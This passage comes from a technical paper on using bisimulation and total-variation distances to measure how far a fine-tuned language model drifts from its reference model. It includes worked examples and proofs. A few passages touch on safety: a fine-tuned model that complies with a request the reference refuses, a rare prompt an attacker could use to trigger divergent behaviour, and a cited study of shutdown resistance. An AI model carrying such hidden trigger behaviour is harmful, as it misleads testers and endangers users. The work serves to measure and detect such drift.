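$$R^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a),\qquad P^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

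The *on-policy bisimulation metric* is the fixed point of the usual equation with these averages in it and no maximum:

$$d^{\pi}(s,t)=|R^{\pi}(s)-R^{\pi}(t)|+\gamma\,K(d^{\pi})\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s),P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

Castro proves that $|V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi}(t)|\le d^{\pi}(s,t)$, so the metric bounds the difference in value under the policy of interest, which the standard metric cannot do.

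Changing the policy can move the distance from 0 to 1, as in an example from *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Kiefer and Tang, 2024). A program has a secret bit and a visible variable. One thread copies the secret bit into the variable, another copies its opposite, and a scheduler (the policy) decides which runs first. If the scheduler tosses a fair coin, an observer sees 0 then 1 or 1 then 0 with equal probability, whatever the secret is, so the two starting states, one for each value of the secret bit, are at distance 0. If the scheduler always starts with the thread that copies the secret bit itself, the first visible value reveals the secret and the distance is 1. A distance that takes the worst case over actions would be 1 under both schedulers.

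However, Castro's metric compares two states under one policy. The museum prompt is at distance zero from itself whether that policy is the reference model or the fine-tuned model. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses the metric in the same way, defining its distance between two states "under the common policy".

It may seem natural to compute one on-policy metric for each model and compare the two. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, bound how much these metrics can differ. With the Kantorovich lifting, their result is

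$$\max_{s,t}|d^{\pi}(s,t)-d^{\pi'}(s,t)|\le\frac{2c_R}{(1-c_T)^2}\,\max_s\|\pi(\cdot\mid s)-\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\|_{TV}.$$

They use it to show that a metric learned for one policy remains a good starting point after a small policy update. But two very different policies can have the same metric, so similar metrics don't imply similar policies. For example, one model might answer "Yes" to every question and another "No", with a reward of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Each model treats all questions alike, so each metric puts all questions at distance zero from one another. The two metrics are therefore equal, even though the models never give the same answer.

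We need a distance from a state under one policy to a state under the other, so we place the two chains side by side in a single chain, as Desharnais and colleagues did with their processes. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, call this combined chain the *direct sum*.

Neither Castro nor Bian and Abate discuss language models, but their constructions combine easily. Let $\pi$ be the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. Each turns the shared MDP into a chain over prefixes. In the direct sum, every prefix $x$ appears twice, as $(x,\pi)$ and as $(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the distance between the models on prompt $x$ is

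$$D(x)=\delta\big((x,\pi),(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the bisimilarity distance. If the label of a prefix is its last token and both models stop after one word, the best coupling for the museum prompt makes the answers agree with probability $0.7+0.1=0.8$. The distance is therefore 0.2. For longer answers the calculation has to follow every prefix that the models can reach, and the token-by-token structure of text simplifies it a great deal.

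*Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) points out that the chain a policy induces no longer contains the actions. If two actions lead to the same state, a policy that always takes one induces the same chain as a policy that always takes the other. Losing the actions is harmless when the state is a prefix and the label is its last token, because the label then includes the chosen token. With a coarser label, such as whether the response contains a refusal, the distance measures only the differences that appear in the labels.

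Averaging the rewards can also hide a difference. Suppose one model receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always receives 0.5, and both then stop. The expected rewards are equal, so if both runs end in the same state, the on-policy distance is zero. A developer who cares about occasional very bad responses could avoid this by labelling good and bad responses differently, or by assigning the reward one step later, in separate states for good and bad outcomes.

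Kiefer and Tang distinguish memoryless policies, which depend only on the current state, from policies that also depend on earlier steps. If a policy depends on earlier steps, the states of the induced chain have to be whole histories. A language model's state is the prefix, which is already a whole history, so the model is memoryless in this sense even when its next word depends on something much earlier in the conversation.

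### User messages as actions

In the side-by-side construction, nobody chooses anything after the prompt, but in a conversation the user sends further messages that can depend on the model's replies. We can include the user by treating the conversation so far as the state, the user's next message as the action, and the model's reply as the transition. The randomness is now in the transitions, and the two models give two MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities.

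Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, draw a model's whole reply as one transition in a diagram of a language-model agent, although in their formal model the tokens are the actions and the language model is the policy. Taking the diagram literally gives the construction we need. Let $P_{\pi}(\cdot\mid h,u)$ be the distribution over conversations after a user sends message $u$ in conversation $h$ and model $\pi$ replies. The label-based distance between conversation $h$ with one model and conversation $h'$ with the other is the least solution of

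$$D(h,h')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\ell(h)\ne\ell(h'),\\[2pt] \displaystyle\max_u K(D)\big(P_{\pi}(\cdot\mid h,u),P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\cdot\mid h',u)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The maximum that made the standard metric unsuitable now makes sense, because it is taken over the messages a user might send instead of over tokens that neither model would write. Bian and Abate note that their results for chains extend to processes with choices if the conditions hold for every choice, which here means every message.

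A user who can try repeatedly makes this distance much larger than the difference in a single reply. Suppose that the reference model always refuses a certain request, and the fine-tuned model complies with probability 0.3 each time, regardless of what came before. Label each conversation by whether the latest reply is a refusal. One request separates the models with probability 0.3, and ten requests do so with probability $1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97$. With no limit on the number of turns, the distance satisfies

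$$D=0.3+0.7\,D,$$

so $D=1$. A discount of 0.9 per turn reduces it to $0.27/0.37\approx 0.73$. It is therefore important to fix the number of turns or the discount before comparing two such distances.

Under this definition, both models also receive the same message at every turn. This is right if the labels show the full text of each reply, because two runs with the same labels so far are the same conversation, and any user would continue them in the same way. With coarse labels, it is a restriction. Both models might refuse a request, one curtly and the other with a suggestion for rephrasing it. A real user would probably respond differently to each, which could lead to different outcomes that the distance doesn't count.

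### A metric between two MDPs

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance directly between states of two different MDPs. Given MDPs $M_1$ and $M_2$ with the same actions, the distance from state $s$ in $M_1$ to state $s'$ in $M_2$ is the fixed point of

$$d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')=\max_a\Big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,K(d^{1\text{-}2})\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),P_2(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big\}.$$

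The direct definition gives the same number as placing the MDPs side by side, provided that the rewards have the same weights. In the side-by-side process, each state leads only to states of its own MDP. Any coupling of the transitions from a state of $M_1$ and a state of $M_2$ therefore pairs states of $M_1$ with states of $M_2$, so distances within a single MDP are not needed. For two MDPs with $n$ states each, the direct definition needs $n^2$ pairs instead of $(2n)^2$.

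The main advance is in what Tao and colleagues prove about the distance. Since it compares states from two different sets, the usual properties of a pseudometric need restating, and they establish three counterparts:

- **Symmetry:** $d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')=d^{2\text{-}1}(s',s)$, so it doesn't matter which MDP comes first.
- **Triangle inequality:** $d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s')\le d^{1\text{-}3}(s,s'')+d^{3\text{-}2}(s'',s')$ for any state $s''$ of a third MDP. If a developer fine-tunes a model in two stages, the total drift is at most the sum of the drifts in each stage.
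- **A bound for identical state spaces:** when both MDPs have the same states, the distance between a state and its counterpart is limited by the differences in rewards and transition probabilities.

The bound matters most for language models, because a model and its fine-tuned version have the same prefixes. Let $\bar R$ be the largest difference in reward between any state of one MDP and any state of the other under the same action. Then

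$$\max_s d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\Big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s,a)|+\frac{\gamma\bar R}{1-\gamma}\,\|P_1(\cdot\mid s,a)-P_2(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_{TV}\Big\}.$$

The proof uses a transport plan that leaves in place all the probability the two distributions share and moves the rest. The amount moved is the total variation distance, and each unit moved adds at most $\bar R/(1-\gamma)$, the largest value the metric can take, to the total. Each unit left in place adds at most $\max_s d^{1\text{-}2}(s,s)$. This maximum appears on both sides of the inequality, with a factor of $\gamma$ on the right, and solving for it gives the bound. If the two MDPs are identical, the bound is zero.

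We can't apply this to two language models by treating them as two policies in the token-level MDP, because $M_1$ and $M_2$ would then be the same MDP and the distance would be zero. The models have to be in the transitions, either as two induced chains or with user messages as actions. For induced chains, suppose that the reward depends only on the text so far. The rewards in the two chains are then equal, and the total variation between the next prefixes is the same as between the next tokens, because different tokens lead to different prefixes. The bound becomes

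$$\max_x d^{1\text{-}2}(x,x)\le\frac{\gamma\bar R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_x\|\pi(\cdot\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\|_{TV}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\bar R=1$, the distance can be at most 10. If the two models' next-token distributions never differ by more than 0.01 in total variation, the bound is 0.9, or 9% of the maximum. With $\gamma=0.99$, the same difference gives a bound of 99 when the maximum is 100, which is almost uninformative. Responses can run to hundreds of tokens, and a discount factor that gives real weight to the last tokens makes the bound very loose. The bound also requires the largest difference over all prefixes, including ones that neither model would ever write.

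In a longer paper, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the same researchers add an on-policy version for two MDPs. They write it with a single policy $\pi$ in both, but nothing in the argument requires this. Once the averages $R^{\pi}$ and $P^{\pi}$ are in place, each side is simply an MDP with one action, and the other side can use $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. Their bound on values then gives

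$$|V^{\pi}(x)-V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x)|\le d^{1\text{-}2}(x,x),$$

so the distance limits how much fine-tuning can change the expected discounted reward on prompt $x$.

The longer paper also allows the two MDPs to have different actions. It pairs each action in one MDP with the most similar action in the other and takes the worst of these matches. This makes sense for a robot and its simulator, which may have different controls. When the actions are user messages, however, measuring drift requires comparing the two models on the same message. Suppose one model answers "Yes" to question A and "No" to question B, and the other does the opposite. If the labels or rewards reflect only the answer, question A for one model matches question B for the other perfectly, and the distance is zero even though both answers have changed.

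Researchers have mostly used metrics between MDPs to study a change of environment. Tao and colleagues test their bounds on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, then use the metric to choose realistic simulators for a wireless network. Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will behave as well in a similar one. They prove a guarantee for policies that are close to optimal in an environment with a known reward. Their separate result for language models keeps the model fixed and measures changes in its inputs by the distance between numerical representations of the text. Fine-tuning changes the model while the environment stays the same, so neither result applies directly.

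### Average or worst case over prompts

The side-by-side construction gives one distance $D(x)$ for each prompt $x$. To get a single number for two models, we have to combine the prompts somehow. If $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a user sends prompt $x$, two obvious choices are

$$D_{\text{avg}}=\sum_x\mu(x)\,D(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\max}=\max_x D(x).$$

The average comes from adding to each chain a starting state that moves to prompt $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$. The labels must show the prompt. Otherwise the coupling could pair question A for one model with question B for the other, and the two models with swapped answers would again look identical if users asked both questions equally often. When the labels show the prompt, pairing two different prompts gives a distance of 1, the largest possible, so the best coupling gives both models the same prompt and the distance is exactly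 $D_{\text{avg}}$. The maximum comes from making the prompt an action, as in the construction with user messages.

These two numbers can be as far apart as possible. Suppose that two models behave identically on every prompt except one, which has probability one in a million, and that on this prompt they behave completely differently. Then

$$D_{\text{avg}}=0.000001\times 1=0.000001,\qquad D_{\max}=1.$$

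Testing on random prompts is unlikely to find the difference. After $n$ independent prompts, the chance of having met the rare one is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$. It is only about 1% after 10,000 prompts, and reaching 95% takes

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})}\approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

prompts. Yet a service that handles a billion requests would receive this prompt about a thousand times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this gap between testing and deployment by estimating the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This works when the tested queries already have some probability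 of producing the behaviour. In the example with one rare prompt, the difference is exactly zero on every other prompt, so a test that misses the rare prompt gives nothing to extrapolate from.

Whether the average is good enough depends on who chooses the prompts. For a museum's help desk, where visitors ask ordinary questions, a difference that affects one request in a million may be acceptable. But an attacker who knows which prompt triggers the difference can send it every time, however rare it is among ordinary users. Castro considers worst-case distances too pessimistic for many practical problems but accepts that they are desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour.

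If the permitted messages include every possible string of characters, some meaningless string will probably make almost any two models behave very differently, so the maximum, $D_{\max}$, will be close to 1 for both harmless and dangerous updates. $D_{\max}$ is more informative over a restricted set of messages, such as a list of requests that a model should refuse, but then it does not bound the difference in behaviour on messages outside the set.

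A compromise is to sort prompts into categories, average within each category, and report the largest average. If the rare prompt belongs to a category that makes up one request in a thousand, the average for that category is 0.001, a thousand times the overall average. A random sample of about 3,000 prompts from that category would have a 95% chance of including the rare prompt, but the developer would have to think of testing that category separately.

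## The distance for models that write one token at a time

Computing the bisimilarity distance normally requires finding the best coupling for every pair of states that two processes can reach. The problem is much simpler for language models when an observer sees every token they write. The best coupling then makes both models write the same token as often as possible at each step, so the distance can be computed from the token probabilities by multiplying and adding.

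### The formula

Let $p$ be the fine-tuned model and $q$ the reference model, and let $p(a\mid x)$ be the probability that $p$ writes token $a$ after prefix $x$. In the side-by-side construction, each prefix has one copy per model, and each copy is labelled with the prefix's last token. Let $\delta(x)$ be the bisimilarity distance between the two copies of $x$. When $x$ is a prompt, $\delta(x)$ is the distance $D(x)$ defined earlier. The end-of-sequence token counts as a token, and a length cap ensures that every response ends.

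The two copies of $x$ have the same label, so by the definition that Fatmi and colleagues use, their distance is the lifted distance between their transitions. Take any coupling $\omega$, in which $p$ writes $a$ and $q$ writes $b$ with probability $\omega(a,b)$. If the tokens differ, the new prefixes have different labels and are at distance 1. If both models write $a$, the new prefixes are the two copies of $xa$, at distance $\delta(xa)$. The expected distance is therefore

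$$\sum_{a\ne b}\omega(a,b)+\sum_a\omega(a,a)\,\delta(xa)=1-\sum_a\omega(a,a)\,\big(1-\delta(xa)\big).$$

Since $1-\delta(xa)$ is never negative, the best coupling makes every $\omega(a,a)$ as large as possible. The marginals limit $\omega(a,a)$ to the smaller of $p(a\mid x)$ and $q(a\mid x)$. One coupling reaches this limit for all tokens at once. It matches that much probability on each token and pairs whatever remains in any way at all. This gives

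$$1-\delta(x)=\sum_a\min\big(p(a\mid x),\,q(a\mid x)\big)\,\big(1-\delta(xa)\big).$$

Once both models have written the same complete response, nothing can separate them and the distance is 0. Applying the equation to each longer prefix until every response has ended gives

$$1-\delta(x)=\sum_{y}\ \prod_{t}\min\big(p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\,q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where the sum runs over all complete responses $y$. The right-hand side is the probability that the two coupled runs write the same response from beginning to end, so $\delta(x)$ is the probability that they differ somewhere. For the one-word answers about the museum, the formula gives $1-(0.7+0.1)=0.2$, as before.

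The calculation compares each prefix only with its own copy, so $n$ prefixes require $n$ distances instead of $n^2$. The last step requires the cap on length. Two identical models that never stop writing are at distance 0, but they produce no complete responses, so the sum would be 0 and the formula would wrongly give a distance of 1.

*Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (Beiglböck and Zona, 2025) and *Estimating causal distances with non-causal ones* (Acciaio, Hou and Pammer, 2025) prove the same formula for general random processes, in other terms. Their *adapted total variation* is based on the least probability that two runs differ, over all couplings that pair the runs step by step without looking ahead. These are the same couplings that define $\delta$, because the state of a language model is the whole text so far. Both papers leave out the factor of ½ in total variation,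 so their values are twice the ones here. The formula is one of the connections between optimal transport for random processes and bisimulation metrics that, as Calo and colleagues remarked in 2024, researchers on the transport side had apparently not yet discovered.

Beiglböck and Zona also write the distance as a sum over positions in the text. Let $\beta(z)$ be the product of the minima along a partial response $z$, which is the probability that both coupled runs begin with $z$. With the factor of ½ restored, their result is

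$$\delta(x)=\sum_{z}\beta(z)\,\big\|p(\cdot\mid xz)-q(\cdot\mid xz)\big\|_{TV},$$

where $z$ ranges over all unfinished responses, including the empty one. Each partial response contributes the total variation between the two next-token distributions, weighted by the probability that the coupled runs are still together at that point. The weight $\beta(z)$ is never more than the probability that either model gives to $z$. A large difference after a rare opening therefore adds little to the distance, and whatever $p$ writes after a token that $q$ never uses adds nothing.

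### An example with two tokens

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 under $p$ and 0.5 under $q$, and is otherwise B. After A, the next token is C with probability 0.9 under $p$ and 0.7 under $q$, and is otherwise D. After B, the two models have the same distribution over what follows, so we can treat all responses beginning with B as a single response.

| Response | Probability under $p$ | Probability under $q$ | Smaller of the two | Product of the smaller token probabilities |
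|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |
| A, D | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The last column gives $\delta=1-0.80=0.20$. The sum over positions gives the same number, with half coming from each token. The first tokens are 0.1 apart in total variation. Both coupled runs write A with probability 0.5, and their next tokens are then 0.2 apart, which adds $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$.

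### Total variation over whole texts

The most direct way to compare two models on a prompt is to take the total variation between their distributions over complete responses:

$$TV(x)=1-\sum_y\min\big(p(y\mid x),\,q(y\mid x)\big).$$

This formula takes the minimum after multiplying the token probabilities, whereas $\delta$ takes it before. In the example, the total variation is $1-0.81=0.19$. The event that separates the models most is the response "A, C", which has probability 0.54 under one and 0.35 under the other.

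Total variation measures how well an observer can tell the two models apart from a single response. Bian and Abate show that if a fair coin decides which model answers, the observer's best possible guess is right with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 TV$, which is 0.595 here.

Total variation is never more than $\delta$. For any response, the product of the smaller token probabilities is at most the product of $p$'s probabilities, and also at most the product of $q$'s. So it is at most the smaller of those two products:

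$$\prod_t\min(p_t,q_t)\le\min\Big(\prod_t p_t,\ \prod_t q_t\Big).$$

Summing over all responses gives $1-\delta\le 1-TV$, and hence $TV\le\delta$.

For a response that both models can write, the two sides are equal only if the same model's probability is lower or equal at every step. This is true of "A, C", where $q$ has the lower probability at both steps. For "A, D", $p$ is more likely to write A but less likely to follow it with D, so the two sides differ. The whole gap of 0.01 between the two distances comes from this response.

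The 0.01 comes from how the two couplings pair runs. Model $p$ writes A more often than $q$ does, so in a tenth of all runs $p$ writes A while $q$ writes B, and these runs can't be made to agree. A coupling of whole texts can fill this tenth entirely with runs in which $p$ continues with C, since there are plenty of them, and match all of $p$'s runs that continue with D to runs of $q$. A step-by-step coupling has to pair the first tokens before the second are known, so $p$ continues with D in a tenth of the mismatched runs, which is 0.01 of all runs.

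Acciaio and colleagues prove how large the gap can become. For responses of at most $T$ tokens,

$$TV\le\delta\le(2T-1)\,TV,$$

and no smaller factor works for every pair of models. Their two-step construction is easy to restate with tokens. Let both models write "A, C" and "B, C" with probability 0.495 each. The remaining 0.01 goes to "B, D" under $p$ and to "A, D" under $q$. The total variation is 0.01. The first tokens differ by 0.01, and the second tokens add about 0.0098 after A and the same after B, so $\delta\approx 0.0296$. As the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches 3. For a response of 500 tokens the factor is 999, so a total variation of 0.001 guarantees almost nothing about $\delta$.

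The two distances can also rank models differently. Suppose a third model differs from $q$ only in its first token, with a total variation of 0.195. Later tokens cannot change which of these two models gives a response the higher probability, so both distances from $q$ are 0.195. The third model is therefore further from $q$ than $p$ is by total variation (0.195 against 0.19), but closer by $\delta$ (0.195 against 0.20).

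The inequality $TV\le\delta$ holds for every labelled Markov chain, not only for text with visible tokens. *On the Complexity of Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity* (Chen, van Breugel and Worrell, 2012) proves it with couplings. If two coupled runs show the same labels throughout, any event an observer could see happens in both or in neither. The event's probabilities in the two chains therefore differ by at most the probability that the labels ever differ, which is $\delta$ for the best coupling.

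Chen and colleagues value the inequality because $\delta$ can be much easier to compute than the total variation between traces. Their algorithm for $\delta$ runs in time polynomial in the size of the chain, while computing the total variation is NP-hard. They also prove that $\delta$ is rational whenever the transition probabilities are. In *Converging from Branching to Linear Metrics on Markov Chains*, Bacci, Bacci and colleagues give a five-state chain with rational transition probabilities in which two states have an irrational total variation, $\sqrt2/4\approx 0.354$, and a bisimilarity distance of 1/2. For a language model, a polynomial algorithm is little help by itself, because the states are prefixes and their number grows exponentially with length. In practice, the distance has to be estimated from sampled responses.

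### What distance zero means

$\delta$ and total variation usually differ, but when every token is visible they are zero for exactly the same pairs of models. One direction follows from the inequality, because if $\delta(x)=0$ then $TV(x)=0$, so both models give every response the same probability.

For the other direction, suppose that both models give every response to $x$ the same probability. The probability of an opening is the sum over all responses that begin with it, so the models also agree on the probability of every opening. Dividing the probability of a longer opening by that of a shorter one gives the next-token probability:

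$$p(a\mid xz)=\frac{p(za\mid x)}{p(z\mid x)}=\frac{q(za\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}=q(a\mid xz).$$

The models therefore assign the same next-token probabilities after every opening they can reach. Each minimum in the formula is then the probability they share, so the products sum to 1 and $\delta(x)=0$.

*Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that, in any labelled Markov chain, two states have a total variation distance of zero exactly when they have the same distribution over traces. When the tokens are visible, this is also equivalent to bisimilarity, so the two models are bisimilar on a prompt exactly when they have the same distribution over responses to it.

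This works because the visible text determines the state. In the earlier examples where equal traces did not imply bisimilarity, two states looked alike but had different futures. Here, two prefixes with the same tokens are the same prefix, so each model has only one distribution over what follows. The result covers only openings that the models can produce themselves. Two models at distance zero on a prompt may still behave differently after an opening that neither would write, such as one that a user supplies as the start of the model's reply.

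### When the observer sees only the meaning

A developer often cares more about what a reply means than about its exact words. Suppose one model always answers the museum question with "No" and the other always answers "Nope". The distance between them is 1 when the tokens are visible, but 0 when the label records only whether the answer is yes or no.

With coarser labels, the derivation fails at the step that set the distance between any two different tokens to 1. The prefixes after "No" and "Nope" can now be at any distance, including zero, so the best coupling may pair different tokens. Finding that coupling once again requires computing distances between different prefixes and solving a transport problem for each pair. The token-level formula still gives an upper bound on the distance, because two runs that produce the same text also have the same labels.

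An example from van Breugel shows how much the numbers can differ. A process tosses a coin without showing the result. If the coin lands tails, the process ends in a triangle. If it lands heads, the process tosses it again and ends in a triangle for heads or a square for tails. One version uses a fair coin, and the other uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.48.

If the first toss were visible, the formula would give

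$$\delta=1-(0.48\times 0.98+0.50\times 1)=0.0296.$$

With the first toss hidden, van Breugel finds a distance of 0.0196. In the best coupling, the fair coin lands heads and the biased coin lands tails with probability 0.02. These runs still look alike at that point, and half of them end in the same shape, so they add only 0.01 to the distance instead of 0.02.

An observer sees an even smaller difference. A square requires heads and then tails, which has probability 0.25 with the fair coin and $0.48\times 0.52=0.2496$ with the biased one. The total variation between the traces is therefore 0.0004, and $\delta$ is 49 times as large. When tokens are visible, $\delta$ is at most 3 times the total variation over two steps, but this bound also fails when labels are coarse.

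In the extreme case, the traces are exactly equal and the distance is still large, as with the earlier pair of processes that toss a coin one step apart. Bian and Abate draw a chain of the same kind, which we can restate as two ways of answering "Is the museum open on Mondays?":

- Model $p$ always begins with "Currently" and then writes "open" or "closed" with probability 1/2 each.
- Model $q$ begins with "Happily" or "Sadly" with probability 1/2 each. It always writes "open" after "Happily" and "closed" after "Sadly".

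The label shows whether the reply so far contains "open", "closed" or neither. Model $q$'s answer is fixed one word earlier than $p$'s, but the label doesn't show this. The total variation is therefore 0, while $\delta=1/2$, as with the coins.

Whether this difference matters depends on what people can do with a partial reply. Somebody who reads only the answers, in any number of separate conversations, will never tell the two models apart. For that reader, total variation is the right distance and $\delta$ is too large. But somebody who can stop a model after its first word and have it finish that same reply ten times can usually tell which model it is. Model $q$ gives the same answer every time, while $p$ does so with probability $2\times(1/2)^{10}\approx 0.002$.

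A developer who doesn't want to count such differences can compare several tokens at a time. Bacci and colleagues define a version of the distance in which a coupling pairs blocks of $k$ steps instead of single steps, so the way it pairs one token can depend on later tokens in the same block. With blocks of two tokens, the distance between the two museum models falls from 1/2 to 0, and the distance in the A, B, C, D example falls from 0.20 to 0.19. The block distance is at least the total variation for every $k$, and the two are equal once a block is long enough to hold a whole response.

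Lengthening the blocks can increase the distance if they still hold only part of a response. Bacci and colleagues give an example of two states whose distance is zero with blocks of four steps but positive with blocks of five. They prove that the distance never increases when the new block length is a multiple of the old one, as in going from two to four to eight. But the amount of computation grows exponentially with the block length $k$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a block of two tokens has ten billion possible values.

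## What a small distance guarantees and what it misses

A small bisimulation distance limits how much fine-tuning has changed a model's expected reward, how much it has changed the probability of anything an observer can see, and how easily somebody could tell the model from its reference. Each limit holds only under its own conditions, and the usual way of fine-tuning on text does not meet the conditions for the limit on expected reward.

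### Expected reward

Ferns and colleagues designed their metric to bound differences in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is no larger than the metric's weight on transitions $c_T$, then

$$c_R\,|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s').$$

Their proof follows the iteration that builds the metric. Let $V_n$ be the best achievable discounted reward over $n$ steps, and $d_n$ the distance after $n$ rounds. Both start at zero, so the bound holds for $n=0$. Now suppose that $c_R|V_n(x)-V_n(y)|\le d_n(x,y)$ for every pair of states, and give each state the score

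$$w_x=\frac{c_R\,\gamma}{c_T}\,V_n(x).$$

Because $\gamma\le c_T$, the scores of $x$ and $y$ differ by at most $d_n(x,y)$. They also lie between 0 and 1, so they are valid scores in the linear program for the Kantorovich lifting. No valid scores can have averages further apart than the lifted distance, so for every action $a$

$$c_R\,\gamma\,\Big|\sum_x\big(P(x\mid s,a)-P(x\mid s',a)\big)V_n(x)\Big|\le c_T\,K(d_n)\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big).$$

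Adding the difference in immediate reward to both sides and taking the maximum over actions gives the same bound for $n+1$. The bound therefore holds after every round and in the limit.

States $s$ and $t$ of the four-state process meet the bound exactly. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 forever makes $v$ worth 10, while $u$ is worth nothing. The process moves to $v$ with probability 0.3 from $s$ and 0.5 from $t$, so

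$$V^*(s)=0.9\times 0.3\times 10=2.7,\qquad V^*(t)=0.9\times 0.5\times 10=4.5.$$

The values differ by 1.8, and multiplying by $c_R=0.1$ gives 0.18, which is the distance between $s$ and $t$.

The bound is often much looser than this, because gains and losses cancel in the value but not in the distance. Suppose one state earns rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0, … and another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Their values are 5.26 and 4.74, so the left side of the bound is 0.05. But their rewards differ by 1 at every step, so the distance is 1.

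We compare two models using Castro's on-policy version of the bound, which also holds when each state follows its own model. If $c_R=0.01$ and $c_T=\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.002 on a prompt means the expected discounted reward has changed by at most 0.2, out of a possible 100.

The two discount factors have to match. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, extended the on-policy bound to metrics with $c_T<\gamma$, but the right side then gains an extra term:

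$$\frac{2c_R(\gamma-c_T)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c_T)}.$$

This term grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The left side of the bound can never exceed $c_R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if $c_T>2\gamma-1$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $c_T$ must be above 0.98, so a metric with $c_T=0.9$ would guarantee nothing about these values, even at distance zero.

The guarantee also depends on the metric adding the immediate difference to the later one. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues (2008), in *Algorithms for Game Metrics*, studied a discounted metric that takes the larger of the two instead. In their counterexample, two states earn 2 and 2.1, then move to states that earn 5 and 8 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the distance is $0.9\times 3=2.7$. The values, scaled by $1-\gamma$, differ by $0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 3=2.71$, which is slightly more than the distance.

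The undiscounted form of the metric bounds the difference in scaled value for every discount factor $\gamma<1$. The bisimilarity distance $\delta$ is a special case of this form. If the labels determine the rewards, and the rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $(1-\gamma)|V(s)-V(t)|\le\delta(s,t)$. For $s$ and $t$, the left side is 0.18 and the right side is 0.2.

### Fine-tuning without a discount

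Han and Hu formulate text generation without a discount, so $\gamma=1$. The condition $\gamma\le c_T$ then requires $c_T=1$, and since the two weights sum to at most 1, the weight on rewards must be 0. The guarantee of Ferns and colleagues therefore gives no information. Their result for $n$ steps doesn't help either, because it also discounts the rewards.

The cap on response length provides a way out. For two models with the same reward function, we can drop the discount and run the iteration for a fixed number of steps, starting from $D_0=0$:

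$$D_{n+1}(x,x')=|R^{\pi}(x)-R^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(x')|+K(D_n)\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid x),P^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\cdot\mid x')\big).$$

The same induction shows that the expected total rewards over $n$ steps differ by at most $D_n$. Chatterjee and colleagues define a similar metric with no limit on the number of steps, and show that it can be infinite. In their example, one process earns 2 and then 5 at every later step, while the other earns 2 and then nothing. The difference can't keep growing forever in this way if both models stop after at most 500 tokens.

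If the only reward is a single score for the finished response, there is a simpler bound. Let the score lie between 0 and 1, and let the labels show every token. Under the best coupling, both models write the same response with probability $1-\delta(x)$, and so receive the same score. Otherwise their scores differ by at most 1. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{score}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\text{score}]\big|\le\delta(x).$$

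For a score between −5 and 5, the right side becomes $10\,\delta(x)$. This guarantee needs no discount and holds for every scoring rule, including rules written later.

A discounted metric gives a far weaker guarantee about the same score. Within $T$ steps, it multiplies each difference in reward by at least $c_R\,c_T^{\,T}$, so the undiscounted rewards can differ by up to

$$\frac{d}{c_R\,c_T^{\,T}}.$$

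With $c_R=0.01$, $c_T=0.99$ and $T=500$, the bound is about $15{,}000\,d$. Scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if the distance $d$ is below about 0.00007.

### Properties of the output

Developers also want to know how often a model does particular things, such as revealing a phone number. If the labels can express such a behaviour, the bisimilarity distance limits how much its frequency can differ between the two models. *Game Refinement Relations and Metrics* (2008) proves that the undiscounted metric equals the largest difference between two states in the value of any *quantitative μ-calculus* formula.

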